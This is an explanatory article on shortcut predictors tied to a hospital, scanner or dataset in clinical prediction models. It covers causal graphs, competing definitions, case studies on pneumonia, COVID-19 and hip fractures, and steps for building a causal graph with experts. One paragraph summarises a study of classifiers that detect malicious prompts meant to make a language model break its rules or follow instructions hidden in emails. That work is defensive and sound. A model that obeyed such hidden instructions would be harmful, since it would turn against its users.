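# Shortcut predictors tied to a site or data source, and how causal graphs help exclude them before training

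## What a site-tied shortcut predictor is, and how to read a causal graph

A clinical prediction model uses what doctors already know about a patient, such as age, blood results or the pixels of an X-ray, to estimate something they don't yet know, such as whether the patient has pneumonia. The unknown outcome is called the prediction target, or Y, and the inputs are called predictors, or features in machine learning. To get enough records, developers often pool them from several sites, which can be hospitals, departments, scanners, laboratories or existing datasets. Records carry traces of the site they came from, and where the target is more common at some sites than at others, those traces help to predict it. Such a trace is a site-tied shortcut predictor. A model that relies on these traces can do well at the sites that supplied its data and badly elsewhere.

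The standard example is a watermark on an X-ray. Bellamy, Hernán and Beam (2022), in *A structural characterization of shortcut features for prediction*, imagine a healthcare system of four hospitals whose developers train a neural network to recognise COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The developers want the network to use signs of disease in the lungs, such as opacity (whitish areas where healthy lung would look dark), as a physician would. But some hospitals treat more COVID-19 patients than others, and each prints its own watermark in the top-right corner of the image. A watermark from a hospital with many COVID-19 patients raises the probability that the patient has the disease, so the network learns to use it. This inference is sound within the four hospitals but fails at a fifth that prints a different watermark or none. The hospitals are hypothetical, but the example has a real precedent.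 DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that COVID-19 classifiers relied on the markers that distinguish left from right on an X-ray.

An ordinary test does not expose the problem if its patients come from the same four hospitals as the training data. The usual score is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who has the disease than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. It runs from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (a perfect ranking), as *Stability and interpretability of penalized logistic regression models*, a study of breast cancer prediction, explains. An AUC of 0.80 means that the model ranks 80 of every 100 such pairs correctly. The AUC measures only ranking, so a model with a high AUC can still be poorly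 calibrated, giving risks that are far too high or too low. It also describes only the patients in the test. If they come from the same four hospitals, the watermark raises the AUC just as it did in training. At a fifth hospital where no X-ray has a watermark, the model can rank patients only by the rest of the image.

Overfitting is a different fault. An overfitted model has learned accidents of its training records and already fails on new patients from the same hospitals, whereas a shortcut passes that test and fails on data that differ systematically. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) drew this distinction for decision rules in general in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. Data leakage in the narrow sense means that information about the test cases gets into training, as when photographs of one object land in both the training and the test set. Jahan, Esha and colleagues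 (2026), in *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?*, treat this error as related to shortcut learning but separate from it. Some researchers use "leakage" far more widely. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, apply it to any spurious relationship that arises from how people collect, sample or process data, which includes site-tied shortcuts. One of their examples is a pneumonia model that did not carry over from one hospital to another.

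### Reading a causal graph

Bellamy and colleagues define shortcuts with a causal graph, also called a directed acyclic graph (DAG). The graph consists of variables joined by arrows, and an arrow from A to B represents a belief that A influences B. The graph has no loops, so no variable can cause itself, even through other variables. The arrows come from clinical and biological knowledge, not from correlations in the data. *The role of causal reasoning and directed acyclic graphs in multivariable regression* points out that leaving out an arrow is also an assumption, namely that there is no direct effect.

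A path is any sequence of arrows that connects two variables, whichever way the arrows point. We expect two variables to be statistically associated if at least one path between them is open, and not otherwise. Three small patterns are enough to work out which paths are open.

In a chain, one thing leads to another, which leads to a third. Piccininni, Konigorski and colleagues (2020), in *Directed acyclic graphs and causal thinking in clinical risk prediction modeling*, use two facts about Alzheimer's disease that together make one:

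APOE ε4 gene variant → Alzheimer's disease → tau protein in the spinal fluid

The chain is open, so carriers of the variant will tend to have more tau. It closes once the middle variable, the disease, is fixed, which epidemiologists call "conditioning" on the disease. If the graph is right, then among people who all have Alzheimer's disease, knowing who carries the variant doesn't help predict tau. Prediction works in both directions along an open path, and an effect can be as informative as a cause. A doctor who measures tau to diagnose Alzheimer's disease is reasoning against the arrow, from effect to cause.

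A common cause sends arrows to two other variables. Smoking causes both lung cancer and cardiovascular disease, an example from Ploddi, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*:

lung cancer ← smoking → cardiovascular disease

This path is also open, so each disease predicts the other without causing it. The path closes among people with the same smoking history.

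The collider behaves the opposite way. It is a variable on the path with two arrows pointing into it, and it keeps the path closed until somebody conditions on it. Weiskopf, Dorr and colleagues (2023), in *Healthcare utilization is a collider*, explain it with two diseases that, for the sake of the example, have nothing to do with each other:

gout → visit to the rheumatology clinic ← rheumatoid arthritis

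One group of students looks at the charts of 10,000 randomly chosen patients and finds a risk ratio of 1.0, meaning people with gout are as likely as others to have rheumatoid arthritis. To save time, another group looks only at the 1,427 who attended the rheumatology clinic and gets a risk ratio of 0.11, as if gout protected against rheumatoid arthritis. This happens because a clinic patient without gout must have come for something else, which is often rheumatoid arthritis. Clinic attendance is the collider here, and conditioning on one of its consequences creates the same false link. The students would also have found it if they had kept only patients with a joint aspiration on file (a needle sample of joint fluid, which rheumatologists take more often than family doctors do).

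In prediction work, an analyst can condition on a variable either by giving it to the model as a predictor or by restricting the dataset to patients who share a value of it. The restriction often goes unnoticed, since a hospital dataset already contains only people who came to the hospital. A path of any length is open if the analyst has conditioned on every collider along it (or on something that the collider causes) and on none of the other variables between its two ends.

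The watermark now takes one line:

COVID-19 → admitting hospital → watermark

Infection affects which hospital admits the patient, and the hospital determines the watermark. This path is a chain, and it is open because nobody has conditioned on the hospital, the middle variable. The fifth hospital prints no watermark, so the arrow from hospital to watermark is absent there.

### Three kinds of predictor

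Bellamy and colleagues sort predictors into three kinds. A non-shortcut predictor connects to the target only through open paths that are conserved across the training and deployment settings. A deployment setting is a place and time in which people will use the model. Their example is lung opacity, because COVID-19 changes the lungs whichever hospital takes the image. A shortcut predictor, such as the watermark, connects to the target through at least one open path that is not conserved. An irrelevant predictor, such as the number of ribs when the target is COVID-19, has no open path to the target in the training data.

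The definition deliberately counts a predictor as a shortcut if it has even one bad path, however many good ones it has. Suppose the hospital with most of the COVID-19 patients also has a scanner that produces paler images. Measured brightness in the lung area would then depend on the disease through real opacity, which is a conserved path, and also through the choice of hospital and scanner, which is not conserved. Brightness is therefore a shortcut predictor, and excluding it loses the good path along with the bad one.

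The definition allows the arrows to run in any direction. Besides the chain from disease to watermark, Bellamy and colleagues draw one graph in which the shortcut and the target share a cause only at the training sites, and another in which the shortcut causes the target only at those sites. A real cause of the target can therefore be a shortcut, if it is a cause only at the training sites. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) paraphrases Bellamy and colleagues too narrowly, attributing to them the view that a shortcut is a feature whose correlation with the label is non-causal.

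Colliders can also produce shortcuts, a possibility that Bellamy and colleagues mention but do not draw. In the gout example, a model for rheumatoid arthritis trained on the clinic's patients will learn that gout lowers the risk. In general practice, patients are not selected by clinic visit, so the path is closed and the learned link is false. Gout is then a shortcut predictor, even though it is an ordinary diagnosis that no one would think to remove from a record as they would crop a watermark from an image.

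Irrelevant predictors may correlate with the target by chance in a small dataset, but with enough data a model learns to ignore them. The other two kinds both predict the target in training. A developer who knows which hospital each record came from can look for a difference between them by checking whether a predictor's link to the target changes from one hospital to the next. Bellamy and colleagues describe a training method, invariant risk minimization, that tries to exploit such changes, so their claim that only causal knowledge can tell the two kinds apart is a little too strong. But this comparison covers only the hospitals in the data, and even a large number of X-rays from four hospitals won't show what a fifth prints in the corner of its images.

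Whether a predictor is a shortcut therefore depends on where people mean to use the model. If the developers intend it only for the original four hospitals, and COVID-19 patients keep going to the same ones, the path through the watermark is conserved. The watermark is then a non-shortcut predictor, and removing it would make the predictions worse with no benefit. If one of the four hospitals opens a new infectious disease ward and draws patients away from the others, the watermark becomes a shortcut, even though the X-rays are made the same way as before. Someone therefore has to list the deployment settings before anyone can decide whether the watermark is a shortcut.

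Bellamy and colleagues acknowledge that their classification is qualitative and informal, because they give no quantitative definition of a "conserved" path. A path is clearly not conserved if an arrow vanishes, like the one to the watermark at the fifth hospital. More often, a link will be somewhat weaker at the new site, and the definition doesn't specify how much weaker is too much. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (2026) works this out for a very simple case, with one stable predictor and one shortcut whose correlation with the target varies between groups of data. The shortcut is the better predictor of the two when its correlation is above a threshold, γ. If its average correlation in training is above γ, the trained classifier relies on the shortcut. That classifier does worse than the stable rule at a new site if the correlation there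 is below γ, and worse than chance if it is negative. Suppose γ is 0.6 and the correlation drops from 0.9 in training to 0.7 at the new site. The link has changed, but the shortcut is still the better predictor. So an expert who reads "conserved" as "exactly the same" will exclude predictors that would have helped, and an expert who reads it more loosely needs measurements from the new site that are rarely available.

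### Other definitions, and where they disagree

The field still has no agreed definition, as Li and colleagues wrote in 2026. Two other recent definitions are similar to that of Bellamy and colleagues, and the three are easy to confuse.

Ploddi and colleagues review methods for making clinical prediction models work in new populations. They describe a shortcut predictor as any site-specific predictor that is associated with the outcome, such as a hospital's watermark on an electrocardiogram. They add that the idea is essentially that of the selection diagram, a causal graph with an extra node for whatever differs between sites. Their description is easier to apply because it doesn't require a graph, but it leaves out the deployment setting.

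Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, come from another field altogether, the automatic choice of an optimisation program to suit a given problem. They split a model's input into a core part and a spurious part and state two conditions in terms of probability:

in training, P(Y | core, spurious) ≠ P(Y | core)

in deployment, P(Y | core, spurious) = P(Y | core)

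Under this definition, the spurious part adds information about Y beyond what the core part gives during training, but adds none once the model is in use. Like Bellamy and colleagues' informal definition, it needs no causal graph, but it is exact. The three definitions agree about the original watermark but disagree about some closely related cases.

| Predictor and deployment setting | A path is not conserved | Associated and site-specific | Adds information in training, none in deployment |
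|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark; new hospital without watermarks | shortcut | shortcut | shortcut |
| Watermark; the same four hospitals, nothing changed | not a shortcut | shortcut | not a shortcut |
| Watermark, where lung opacity alone decided which hospital took the patient; new hospital without watermarks | shortcut | shortcut | not a shortcut |
| Watermark; new setting where the same mark belongs to a hospital with few COVID-19 patients | shortcut | shortcut | usually not a shortcut |
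| Gout as a predictor of rheumatoid arthritis, learned at the clinic; general practice | shortcut | unclear | shortcut |

In the third row, the graph is COVID-19 → lung opacity → hospital → watermark. On its own, the watermark has an open path to the disease, and that path breaks at the new hospital. But a model that already has the opacity learns nothing more from the watermark, even in training, so the watermark is harmless by Tanaka and colleagues' definition. Their definition handles this case better, at least when the model measures opacity well. If the model measures it poorly, the watermark supplies some of the missing information and is a shortcut again.

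The fourth row is a counterexample to the definition by Ploddi and colleagues. In the new setting, the watermark's association with COVID-19 is reversed, which is worse for a model that relies on it than no association at all. But the watermark still carries information about COVID-19, so it fails their second condition and doesn't count as a shortcut, unless the core predictors determine the diagnosis so fully that the watermark adds nothing. The definition can be fixed by asking whether the relationship is the same in both settings, rather than whether it disappears in the second. The formal notion of a stable set of predictors rests on that question. Gout is a common disease, so it is hard to call it site-specific, though its link to arthritis in these data certainly is. The wording of Ploddi and colleagues leaves open whether "site-specific" describes the predictor or the link.

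Definitions differ more over cues that work everywhere. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls a correlation spurious if the predictor is not relevant to the task as its developers intend it, and says a shortcut appears when a model relies on such a correlation. Its running example is a classifier that uses the background to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Waterbirds spend more time on water in the world as well as in the dataset, but the developers wanted a model that uses the bird itself. DeGrave and colleagues also use "shortcut" in this wider sense when they warn that their networks could recognise a patient's sex at outside hospitals as well as at the original ones. If more men than women have COVID-19 in both places, using sex will raise the AUC in both, and a test at a new hospital will not reveal the shortcut. Under Bellamy and colleagues' definition,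 sex would then be a non-shortcut predictor.

*Mask of Truth* describes a harder case, a model that used pacemakers as a clue to an enlarged heart. A pacemaker does not enlarge the heart, but heart disease can plausibly lead to both, and that common cause exists in every hospital. The path is conserved and the clue is sound where doctors implant pacemakers in much the same patients, but the clue is a shortcut where few patients can get one. Someone who judges clues by relevance will object to it in both places, with some reason, because patients with pacemakers already have a cardiologist and finding them adds little. That objection is about usefulness, and a model can be open to it and still be reliable at a new site.

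Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 65 papers to see what researchers object to in practice, and found both attitudes and two more. Some researchers object that a correlation is irrelevant to the task, some that it will not generalise, some that no human would use it, and some that it is socially or ethically harmful. Very few of the papers relied on causal theory or a formal causal definition. The choice of objection hardly matters for a site-tied mark such as a hospital's watermark, because the first three all apply and, in a clinic, the fourth probably does too. It matters for pacemakers and patient sex, because someone who cares only about performance at new sites has no reason to exclude either predictor if its link to the target holds there.

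The definitions also apply the term "shortcut" to different things. Geirhos and colleagues apply it to a decision rule. Li and colleagues call one feature a shortcut relative to another for a given trained model, based on the errors that model makes when the two features conflict. Both definitions require a model to examine. Bellamy and colleagues apply the term to the predictor, so someone who knows the hospitals can identify a shortcut before any model exists.

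## How a hospital's or scanner's traces come to predict the outcome

A site's traces become a shortcut when two things are true of the training data. The site leaves a mark on its records that a model can detect, and the outcome is more common at some sites than at others. In the chain COVID-19 → hospital → watermark, each condition corresponds to one of the arrows. A short formula shows why both are necessary:

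P(Y | trace) = the sum, over all sites, of P(Y | site) × P(site | trace)

If a trace is related to the outcome only through the site, as a watermark is, then P(Y | trace) is the sum of P(Y | site) × P(site | trace) over all sites. If every site has the same rate of disease, the sum equals that rate whatever the trace. If all sites leave identical traces, P(site | trace) is each site's share of the records, and the sum is the overall rate. A trace therefore helps predict the outcome only if it helps distinguish sites with different rates of disease.

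### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

The best-known demonstration is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, by Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018). They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from the Indiana University network. They trained neural networks to recognise pneumonia on images from NIH, Mount Sinai and both together, and used the Indiana images only for testing. No NIH or Mount Sinai patient appeared in both the training and the test data, so a network could not score well by memorising patients.

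The pneumonia rate was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, but only 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% at Indiana. A network trained to identify the hospital system from the image was right for over 99.9% of test images from both NIH (22,050 of 22,062) and Mount Sinai (8,386 of 8,388). About 10% of images in the pooled NIH and Mount Sinai data showed pneumonia, and knowing only where an image came from raises that estimate to 34% or lowers it to 1%.

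The network could identify the hospital without the most obvious clue, a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into a grid of 49 regions and found that, on average, about 36 of them were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. A deep network's output for one region also depends on its surroundings, so the regions are not fully separate tests. Still, the result suggests that the trace was spread through the image, perhaps by differences in processing or file compression.

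The AUCs on each test set were as follows.

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

In the bottom row, the network trained on both hospitals scores 0.931 on their pooled patients, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the same patients taken one hospital at a time. The pooled score is higher because pooling adds pairs of patients from different hospitals, which a network that recognises the hospital can rank easily, and not because pneumonia is any easier to see.

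### Why sorting by hospital alone scores 0.86

Zech and colleagues also tried a rule that ignores the image and assigns each patient their hospital's average pneumonia rate. It scored 0.861 on the pooled test set. This score can be calculated from a, the share of pneumonia cases that come from Mount Sinai, and b, the share of patients without pneumonia who come from Mount Sinai.

For each pair of a random positive and a random negative, there are three possibilities, and the AUC counts a tie as half:

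- The positive is from Mount Sinai and the negative from NIH. This has probability a(1 − b), and the rule ranks the pair correctly.
- The positive is from NIH and the negative from Mount Sinai. This has probability (1 − a)b, and the rule gets the pair wrong.
- Both are from the same hospital. This has probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), and the rule gives a tie.

Adding the correct pairs to half of the ties gives

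AUC = a(1 − b) + ½[ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)] = ½ + (a − b)/2

In the full dataset, Mount Sinai supplied 14,515 of the 15,868 positives (a = 0.915) and 27,881 of the 138,648 negatives (b = 0.201), which gives an AUC of 0.857. In the test set, a is slightly higher, about 0.92, which raises the AUC to the 0.86 that Zech and colleagues measured.

The same arithmetic can account for the 0.931. With a = 0.92 and b = 0.20, 73.6% of pairs set a Mount Sinai positive against an NIH negative. Another 18.4% are both from Mount Sinai and 6.4% are both from NIH. Imagine a model that always places Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients, and within each hospital ranks them as well as the jointly trained network did. Its AUC would be

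0.736 + 0.184 × 0.805 + 0.064 × 0.733 = 0.931

The inputs were rounded, so a match this close is partly luck, and it doesn't prove that the network worked this way. The network trained only on Mount Sinai images scored 0.862 on the pooled test, although it had no NIH images from which to learn the difference in rates. Something else must therefore explain part of how it ranked one hospital's images against the other's. Most Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, so their X-rays may have looked worse.

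### Changing only the pneumonia rate

To test whether the difference in rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues built five datasets that differed mainly in the gap between the two hospitals' pneumonia rates. Each had 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5% and equal rates in men and women. The last column below gives the AUC, calculated with the formula above, of a rule that uses only the hospital at each dataset's rates.

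| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | AUC, both hospitals pooled | AUC, Indiana | Hospital alone (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 | 0.76 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 | 0.71 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 | 0.71 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 | 0.76 |

When the outcome is equally common at both training hospitals, knowing the hospital doesn't help predict it, and the network does about as well at Indiana as at the training hospitals. As the two rates diverge in either direction, the score at the training hospitals rises and the Indiana score gradually falls. The hospitals and their scanners are the same in every row, so their traces alone cannot explain the pattern.

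The rise on the internal test is much better established than the fall at Indiana. Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, and the 95% confidence intervals for its highest and lowest scores overlap (0.645 to 0.819 and 0.552 to 0.730). In the original data, the network trained on both hospitals scored highest of the three at Indiana (0.815), perhaps because it had seen more varied images. The often-quoted drop from 0.931 to 0.815 therefore shows how far the internal test overstated the network's ability, not that pooling the hospitals' data made predictions at Indiana worse.

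The gap in rates reflected both differences in disease and differences in labelling. All of Indiana's images came from outpatients, while Mount Sinai's came mostly from inpatients. Mount Sinai's labels also came from software that counted an image as positive whenever the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two sites used. Because a network learns to predict the recorded outcome, a difference in labelling can create a shortcut even between hospitals whose patients are equally ill.

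The problem can also arise within a single hospital. Among Mount Sinai's portable X-rays, a network could tell the inpatient wards from the emergency department in all 6,254 test images, and the pneumonia rate was 41.1% in the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. Zech and colleagues found out how the network did this only when they looked through the images afterwards. The wards used Konica Minolta scanners, while the emergency department used Fujifilm ones, whose images the hospital's archive stored with the colours inverted, so that air looked white. This trace identified the department perfectly but barely helped predict pneumonia. The emergency department took only 2,235 of the 31,076 portable images and had a similar pneumonia rate, so the formula gives an AUC of just 0.51 for sorting by department. A trace that is easy to detect can be nearly harmless if a and b are close together.

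### Positives and negatives from different datasets

At the other extreme, developers take all their positive cases from one source and all their negatives from another. Then a is 1, b is 0, and the source alone gives an AUC of 1. DeGrave and colleagues noticed that many COVID-19 classifiers published in 2020 were trained on data close to this, because researchers had combined a new collection of COVID-19 X-rays with one from before the pandemic.

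DeGrave and colleagues recreated this situation with two datasets. In the first, the COVID-19 images came from GitHub-COVID, a collection of 408 X-rays taken from journal figures and websites, and the negatives were the same 112,120 NIH images that Zech and colleagues had used. The second was meant to be a fairer test. Its positives and negatives came from the same region of Spain and a shared research team, but they still belonged to two collections that covered different hospitals and years. Both datasets led to almost the same failure. Networks trained on the GitHub and NIH images had an AUC of 0.992 on new images from those sources and 0.76 on the Spanish images. Networks trained on the Spanish images fell from 0.995 on new Spanish images to 0.70 on the GitHub and NIH images. Measured from the chance level of 0.5, performance fell by about half in the first case and 60% in the second.

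DeGrave and colleagues checked several other possible causes of the drop in AUC. Simpler models did no better at the new site, so the size of the network did not explain the drop. The gap also remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it. This check addressed the possibility that the GitHub images showed more obvious disease, since authors choose clear cases for their figures.

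They also altered the suspected clues directly. When they swapped the left-right markers between two images, the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about one half for the negative patient, but fell only from nearly 100% to about 99% for the positive one. Hardly any of 1,000 swaps of random patches of equal size had as large an effect. Moving a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 images, also raised the estimate. These are single examples, but they show that the markers and the patient's position changed the predictions, which a correlation between the datasets and the diagnosis could not establish.

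DeGrave and colleagues warn that a test at a new hospital can miss a shortcut, and this applies to more than a patient's sex. Their networks could also detect the projection of an X-ray (whether the beam passed through the patient from front to back or back to front) on outside images as well as familiar ones. Patients' positions also differed between positives and negatives in a similar way in both datasets. Shortcuts may therefore have contributed to the outside scores of 0.76 and 0.70 too.

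DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. That goes further than their evidence, which shows that a network can recognise sex or projection but not how much a COVID-19 classifier relies on them. Projection would probably have been a poor guide between these two datasets, because its link with COVID-19 in one was reversed in the other. Front-to-back images made up 26% of the GitHub collection and 40% of the NIH one, but 58% of the Spanish COVID-19 collection and 5% of its counterpart.

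Zech and colleagues had raised a similar possibility about portable scanners. Hospitals commonly use them for patients who are too ill to move, so a network that recognises a portable scan might predict pneumonia fairly well almost anywhere. Like the pacemakers, this clue could be reliable at new sites but of little use to a doctor, who already knows the patient couldn't get out of bed.

Researchers still combine datasets in this way. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) examines a public collection of brain MRI scans in which the images without tumours came from one source and the images with tumours from others. A classifier that used only information from the file header, and no anatomy, separated the two groups with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies in each class) of 0.959, against 0.5 for guessing. With the same kind of information, a classifier could identify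 which of four classes an image belonged to (three types of tumour or none) with a balanced accuracy of 0.652, against 0.25 for guessing. Adding simple summaries of overall brightness raised this to 0.830. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly describes a network that identified almost perfectly which of four commonly used public chest X-ray collections an image came from.

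### Scanners and orders within one hospital system

Hospital routines leave traces too, since doctors order images differently for patients they suspect have the disease. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables*, using 23,557 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai's hospitals and clinics. They trained models to predict 20 things from the image: whether the hip was fractured, five facts about the patient, such as age and a recent fall, and 14 facts about the hospital's handling of the case. All 20 predictions were better than chance. The AUC was 1.00 for the scanner that took the image, 0.79 for whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority, and 0.78 for the fracture itself.

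Hospital variables, such as the scanner, the department and the priority of the order, predicted fractures better than the X-ray did. A model that used only these variables reached 0.89, and adding the image did not improve it.

Badgeley and colleagues then examined how much of the image model's score of 0.78 depended on these associations. They tested the same model on a different set of patients, pairing each image that showed a fracture with an otherwise similar image without one.

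| How the researchers chose the images without fractures | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Same age and sex | 0.76 |
| Similar on all patient variables, including pain and falls | 0.67 |
| Similar on patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

Once fractures were no longer associated with particular patients, scanners and orders, the model did little better than chance. Matching on age and sex alone, which is all that many public datasets allow, would have missed almost all of the problem. However, the drop from 0.77 to 0.67 came after matching on patient variables such as pain or a recent fall, which are not traces of the site. Only the further drop to 0.52 came after matching on hospital variables as well.

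The result reflects this model more than hip X-rays in general. Badgeley and colleagues shrank the images to 299 by 299 pixels and passed them through a network trained on everyday photographs. They summarised the network's output in ten numbers, and for eight of these, the scanner explained the differences between images better than any other variable. A model with those inputs had plenty of information about the scanner and perhaps very little about thin fracture lines. When the same researchers applied the matching test to a hip-fracture model from Adelaide, its AUC was 0.99 both before and after matching. That model used detailed crops of the hip joint, and its training images all came from emergency patients, so fractures were less closely linked to hospital routines. The Adelaide patients could be matched on fewer variables, which makes the test less strict. Even so, an AUC of 0.99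 is strong evidence that image models don't have to depend on such clues.

### Blank cells in a table

In tabular data, the pattern of missing values can identify the site, because sites differ in what they measure and record. Li, Al Jorf and colleagues (2026), in *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts*, came across this while studying patients with spinal cord injuries at a Swiss centre. They planned to predict, among other things, whether a patient had a pressure injury, which is skin damage from lying or sitting too long. The 250 records came from three groups. Two were rehabilitation groups of 94 and 48 records, each with 65 variables, including information on pressure injuries. The third was a comparison group of 108 patients without hospital-acquired pressure injuries, and its records had only 36 variables.

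The model scored an AUC of about 0.95, even after Li, Al Jorf and colleagues had removed the stage of the injury, which defines the target. Individual clinical predictors scored only 0.58 to 0.81. The researchers concluded that the model was detecting which measurements a group had received, and they dropped the target from their results. The study's design is better evidence for this than the gap in AUC, because the groups with and without injuries differed systematically in which values were missing. The gap is not conclusive on its own, since several modest predictors can combine into a strong one.

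Filling in missing values does not necessarily remove such a trace. A common method replaces each missing number with the median of the known ones. If no one in the comparison group had their albumin measured, they all get the same albumin value, and a flexible model can learn to identify the group by that value. No single column looks suspicious, and each may be a good predictor where doctors have measured it.

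### Pooled studies outside medicine

The same mechanism operates when people combine small datasets into a large one. Schuler and Schuler (2026), in *Diagnosing source-nested label confounding in pooled biological data*, trained a network to distinguish mutant mice from normal controls using 3D skull scans. The 5,814 scans came from 23 studies, and most controls came from four studies that contained no mutants. The network was right 87.2% of the time, slightly less often than a rule that used only the study each mouse came from (87.4%).

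The network's mistakes suggest that it relied on traces of the source study. It misclassified as mutants 4% of the controls from the four control-only studies, but 68% of the controls from the other studies. In those other studies, it misclassified every control from the most widely used laboratory strain and its close relatives, which in training had appeared almost entirely in studies that supplied mutants. Much of this trace was biological, since a mouse's strain affects the shape of its skull. Correcting the scans for differences between scanners would not have removed that part.

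Schuler and Schuler also found that such errors can be mistaken for discoveries. A second network predicted which gene was mutated, and in 18 of its 20 mistakes it confused genes from the same study and strain. A network that recognised only the study and strain would make the same mistakes. But laboratories tend to study related genes together, and some of the confused genes belong to one family, so a biologist might take the confusion as evidence that these genes have similar effects on the skull.

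*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) gives an example from computer security. It studies classifiers that detect malicious prompts, which are texts meant to make a language model break its rules or obey instructions hidden in, say, an email. The training data combined 17 datasets, of which six were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless. One of the harmless datasets consisted of emails from the energy company Enron, so a classifier could do well on it by learning that texts formatted like Enron's emails are safe. Fomin's main classifier used the internal activity of the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Its AUC was 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, and 0.912 when Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it. A separate classifier, trained to identify which dataset a prompt came from, was right 96.6% of the time.

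That last figure shows that the traces exist, not that the malicious-prompt classifier used them. In a version of the classifier built on more interpretable features, Fomin found that the weights of 14 of the 50 most influential features depended on particular datasets being present. Removing those 14 changed the AUC by only 0.1 percentage points, apparently because other features carried the same information. The gap was also large, 12.5 points in accuracy, for datasets with a real mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, where knowing the dataset isn't enough to tell whether a prompt is harmful. A new dataset brings new kinds of attack as well as new formatting, and even a classifier with no shortcuts might miss some of those attacks. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that shortcuts caused the gap.

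## Drawing the causal graph with experts

Zech and colleagues learned only after training, when they looked through the images, that Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department used different brands of scanner. A radiographer at the hospital could probably have told them beforehand. People who work at a site know many such differences without knowing that they matter to a prediction model. Drawing a causal graph with them is a way to collect that knowledge before training starts.

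*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) divides the design of a prediction model into four stages. In problem conceptualization, the team chooses the target, the inputs and where people will use the model. In causal description, it draws the causal graph. In feasibility analysis, it checks whether enough reliable predictors remain and whether the hospital has the money, computing power and data that a solution needs. In deployment strategies, it decides how to handle the unreliable predictors, for example by removing them or letting the model adapt after release. Teams may repeat stages, for example when they have too few reliable predictors and need to collect another variable.

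The first two stages come down to seven steps:

1. Fix the target and the moment of prediction.
2. Name the deployment settings.
3. List the candidate predictors and how each site records them.
4. Ask what differs between sites.
5. Add a site node with an arrow to each thing that differs.
6. Add the causes that nobody measured.
7. Write down the reason for every arrow left out.

The advice on unmeasured causes and missing arrows comes from general guides to causal graphs. *How to develop causal directed acyclic graphs for observational health research* (Poppe, Steen and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 11 of these guides. They are about estimating the effect of a treatment or habit, so they begin by defining one exposure and one outcome. A prediction team has many predictors and no single exposure, so it begins with the target instead.

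### Target, moment and settings

The moment of prediction matters because the hospital keeps treating patients after it. *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019) describes a model that predicted death from pneumonia. It was trained on hospital inpatients but intended for triage, the decision whether to admit a patient at all. The model learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die, but their lower risk came from the hospital's tendency to send them straight to intensive care. A low risk score for someone with asthma is dangerously wrong at triage, because the patient has not yet been admitted. A team that sets the moment of prediction at arrival will see that intensive care comes later and cannot be a predictor. Intensive care still belongs on the graph because it explains why asthma looked protective.

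The deployment settings can be times as well as places. Butler and colleagues count a hospital, a period, a study or a combination of these as an environment, so the same hospital can count as two environments, one before a software update and one after.

For each candidate predictor, the team then notes how the value gets into the record. Butler and colleagues give the examples of a model trained on body mass index measured in a clinic but used where patients report their own weight and height, and of the Glasgow coma scale, a consciousness score that can vary with the assessor. In such cases the graph needs a node for the patient's true state, another for the recorded value, and an arrow from the first to the second. Only one of the 11 guides that Poppe and colleagues reviewed explains how to draw this kind of measurement error. That guide leaves this step to the end, which is reasonable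 for a study of one treatment. A team looking for site-tied shortcuts should do it early, since watermarks, scanner traces and blank cells all enter at the recording stage.

### Finding out what differs between sites

Butler and colleagues sort the differences by where they come from. They offer these as prompts for thinking, and admit that the categories overlap and don't cover everything.

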